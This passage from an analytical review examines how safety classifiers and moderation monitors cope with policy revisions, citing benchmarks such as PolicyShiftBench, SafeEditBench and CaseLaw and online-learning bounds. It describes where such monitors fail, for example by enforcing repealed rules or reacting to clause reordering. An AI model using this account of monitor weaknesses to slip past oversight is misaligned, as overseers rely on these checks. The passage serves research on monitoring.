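In both tests, the measure of character sequences stayed below its threshold, while the share of missed toxic comments exceeded its threshold. At these settings, a detector that used only the text would have missed both changes.

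The improvement on DynaHate is smaller than it looks. About 55 per cent of the test comments are toxic, so a classifier that flagged every comment would detect all the toxic ones and be 55 per cent accurate. The reported figures imply that the selective update raised the share of harmless comments flagged from about 63 to 71 per cent. Xin and colleagues also chose the updated classifier's threshold using DynaHate data, aiming to detect 85 per cent of toxic comments. The original classifier kept a threshold chosen on Jigsaw data, so some of the gain may come from the new threshold rather than the selected examples.

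The comparison with random examples has another problem. Dividing the share of all comments that are toxic and missed by the miss rate should give the share of comments that are toxic. On Civil Comments, this gives one half for no update and for selected examples, but one third for random examples. These results can't all come from the same test set, although the study's design requires it.

DriftGuard does not isolate the effect of a change in the labelling rule. Its Civil Comments test follows one labelled collection over time, so it mainly tests input shift. Moving from Jigsaw to DynaHate may change the rule, since an insult that isn't aimed at any group could be toxic without being hate speech. But the comments change too, so this test can't separate the two effects. Xin and colleagues leave policy changes to future work.

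Each test compares only one reference batch with one later batch, so it can't show how long the system takes to detect a change or how often it raises a false alarm on a long stream of comments. The measure of missed toxic comments uses the true labels, which a deployed system might receive late or not at all.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Some classifiers receive the text of the current policy along with each request. If $p_t$ is the text in force in round $t$, the correct label can be written as

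$$c_t(x) = c(p_t, x),$$

where $c$ is a fixed function that gives the correct label for any policy and any request. A revision changes $p_t$, which is now part of the input, but leaves $c$ unchanged. What would be a change of rule for a monitor that sees only requests is input shift for a monitor that also reads the policy.

A comparator that applies every text correctly never has to switch, so $k = 0$ and the static bounds apply even while the policy changes. If the monitor has already learned $c$, an announced revision causes no mistakes.

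In practice the monitor has only an approximation of $c$, which may fail on unfamiliar text. If a new clause covers 1 per cent of 10,000 daily requests and the monitor misapplies it to a third of those, it makes about 33 mistakes a day, or 3,400 over 103 days. A monitor that doesn't learn from labels will keep making these mistakes for as long as the clause is in force, but SWIN's bound for learning one added feature from correct labels was about 26.5 expected mistakes in total. Reading the policy is most useful right after a revision, before many new labels have arrived.

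The written policy also doesn't settle its own ambiguous clauses or show unannounced changes in how reviewers label. But if the policy is the criterion, a monitor that doesn't follow its reviewers can be an advantage. If they gradually become more lenient while the monitor keeps applying the text, its decisions will differ from theirs more often, which could alert the operator to the change.

### One image under several policies

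One way to test whether a classifier uses the policy text is to show it the same content under policies that require different decisions. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an image benchmark of this kind, PolicyShiftBench. It has 2,000 test cases made from 265 images, or about 7.5 prompts per image on average. Of these images, 262 should be blocked under at least one prompt and allowed under at least one other.

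The benchmark has 28 policies, each covering one of seven risk categories in a particular setting. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in educational images, while a family policy blocks it everywhere. Every prompt contains one policy from each category, and the image is unsafe if any of the seven blocks it.

To produce the labels, Song and colleagues had three AI models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon or a medical context. They took a majority vote on each fact and used a program to apply the policies to the results, so a change of policy changes the label in a known way. In a blind test, people agreed with the labels in 88 to 90 per cent of cases.

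A monitor could work in the same way. Once a developer has written a revision as a program, the monitor could apply the new rule immediately, without relearning anything. But it could still record facts wrongly, and a new prohibition might depend on a fact it had not been recording.

The main measure is the *Policy Shift Score*. It is based on pairs of prompts with the same image and risk category but different correct decisions. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the classifier gets both decisions right, calculated for each combination of image and category and then averaged over all combinations. A classifier that ignores the policy scores 0, and one that flips a coin for each prompt scores 25 on average.

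Song and colleagues also trained two classifiers, PolicyShiftGuard-3B and PolicyShiftGuard-7B. Part of the training pairs a policy that blocks an image with one that allows it, and teaches the classifier to give the image a higher unsafe score under the blocking policy. The table shows accuracy on policies from the families used in training, accuracy on 12 held-out policies, and the average Policy Shift Score.

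| Classifier | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 72.1 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6% | 61.1% | 64.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 70.1% | 78.3% | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5% | 50.7% | 4.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 1.6 |

Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety classifier, almost never changed its decision correctly. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was far better at this, so training on pairs helps. Removing the part of the training objective that compares the two policies in a pair lowered its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 76.9 to 59.2.

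Even so, PolicyShiftGuard-7B was 16 percentage points less accurate on the held-out policies. These policies don't seem inherently harder, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini both did better on them than on the familiar ones. More likely, PolicyShiftGuard partly learned the particular policies in its training data. The held-out figure is more relevant to an operator, since the text of a revision is new.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan et al., 2026) studied what happens when a classifier learns only one policy. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, pairs each unsafe image with a nearly identical one edited to remove the unsafe part. People labelled the same 62 pairs under five policies, from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss.

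A model trained on L1 alone had 100 per cent accuracy on L1 but an F1 score of zero on each of the other four policies, because every L1 training label was "safe" and the model learned to output only that label. Training on L4, which is close to ordinary social norms, is a fairer test. It raised the F1 score on L4 from 70.9 to 73.7 but lowered it on the stricter L5 from 70.3 to 58.4.

Piao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning generally made the model less dependent on its training policy than ordinary fine-tuning did. But their best version scored 49.4 overall on SafeEditBench, compared with 48.7 for the model before training, a difference too small to mean much with so few images. Song and colleagues report a score of 61.7 for PolicyShiftGuard-7B on the same benchmark.

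### Edited policies for text

Experiments on text show the same weakness. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a supplied policy, deleted from the policy only the clauses they broke, and asked classifiers to judge the conversations again, so that the correct verdict was now "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict correctly in 64 per cent of cases, or 82 per cent when it reasoned at length first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to follow supplied policies, did so in only 36 per cent, so a monitor like it would keep enforcing many prohibitions after they were repealed.

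Changing the order of the clauses also affected the verdicts, although it doesn't change any correct label. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7 per cent with the original order to an average of 74.2 per cent across three orders. Such an edit counts as no change under $\Delta$, but it can still cause a monitor that reads the policy to make more mistakes.

Li and colleagues trained their own classifier with varied lists of clauses and required it to name the clause behind each "unsafe" verdict. On a benchmark with reordered and deleted clauses, the classifier was right in 72.2 per cent of cases, barely more than DynaGuard-8B's 71.8 per cent. *SingGuard* (2026) also warns that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The paper's training method relabels the same content under edited policies, including edits that change its label from safe to unsafe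 or the reverse.

An operator can also express a policy through examples instead of instructions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) introduces a benchmark from the social network Bluesky for comparing the two approaches. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses examples in a moderation system for the social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote). The system describes each post in a fixed format, finds the 16 most similar cases in a library, and labels the post by a vote among those that are similar enough. When the policy is revised, moderators update the cases in the library without changing the underlying models.

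To test this, Lu and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women. The posts can include text, images and video, and moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. A policy revision then changed the labels of 10,000 posts but not the posts themselves, so the experiment tests a change of rule. The table gives the average recall over the four levels on the 5,000 posts set aside for testing. Recall is the share of posts at a level that the system assigns to that level.

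| Method | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| General model given the policy text | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned model with an editable library | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

The fine-tuned model's accuracy is close to what it would be if the model were still applying the old rule. It would then be right on about 77 per cent of the four-fifths of posts whose labels didn't change, and on few of the rest, for a total slightly above 61 per cent. The general model's accuracy fell less, but it was the least accurate model both before and after the revision.

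CaseLaw's advantage requires relabelling. If a fifth of the 40,000 cases in its library changed labels, moderators had to correct about 8,000. The result suggests that the remedy of relabelling old requests under the new text can work on real posts, but the evidence comes from the platform's own researchers and covers a single revision in one subject area.

### No measurements of regret

None of these studies measures regret or tests Fixed Share, coin betting or any other algorithm for tracking shifting experts. Piet and colleagues come closest, because their data form a dated sequence and they compare a fixed detector with one retrained on true labels. The two detectors differ by about 140 missed jailbreaks, but this difference is not regret, because the retrained detector is another learner rather than the best detector, or sequence of detectors, in hindsight.

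The image benchmarks present each policy without any feedback, so they test how well a classifier applies a policy and not how quickly it learns one. Lu and colleagues compare performance before and after the moderators update the library, so their results leave out any mistakes made in between.

Their posts could still provide a direct test. Suppose a researcher presented all 50,000 in random order, revealed the correct label after each prediction, and switched to the revised labels halfway through. A classifier that kept applying the old rule perfectly would make about 5,000 mistakes in the second half. With 100 experts, including one that is right under the old policy and another that is right under the revised one, Fixed Share would make at most about 725 mistakes in expectation over the whole run.
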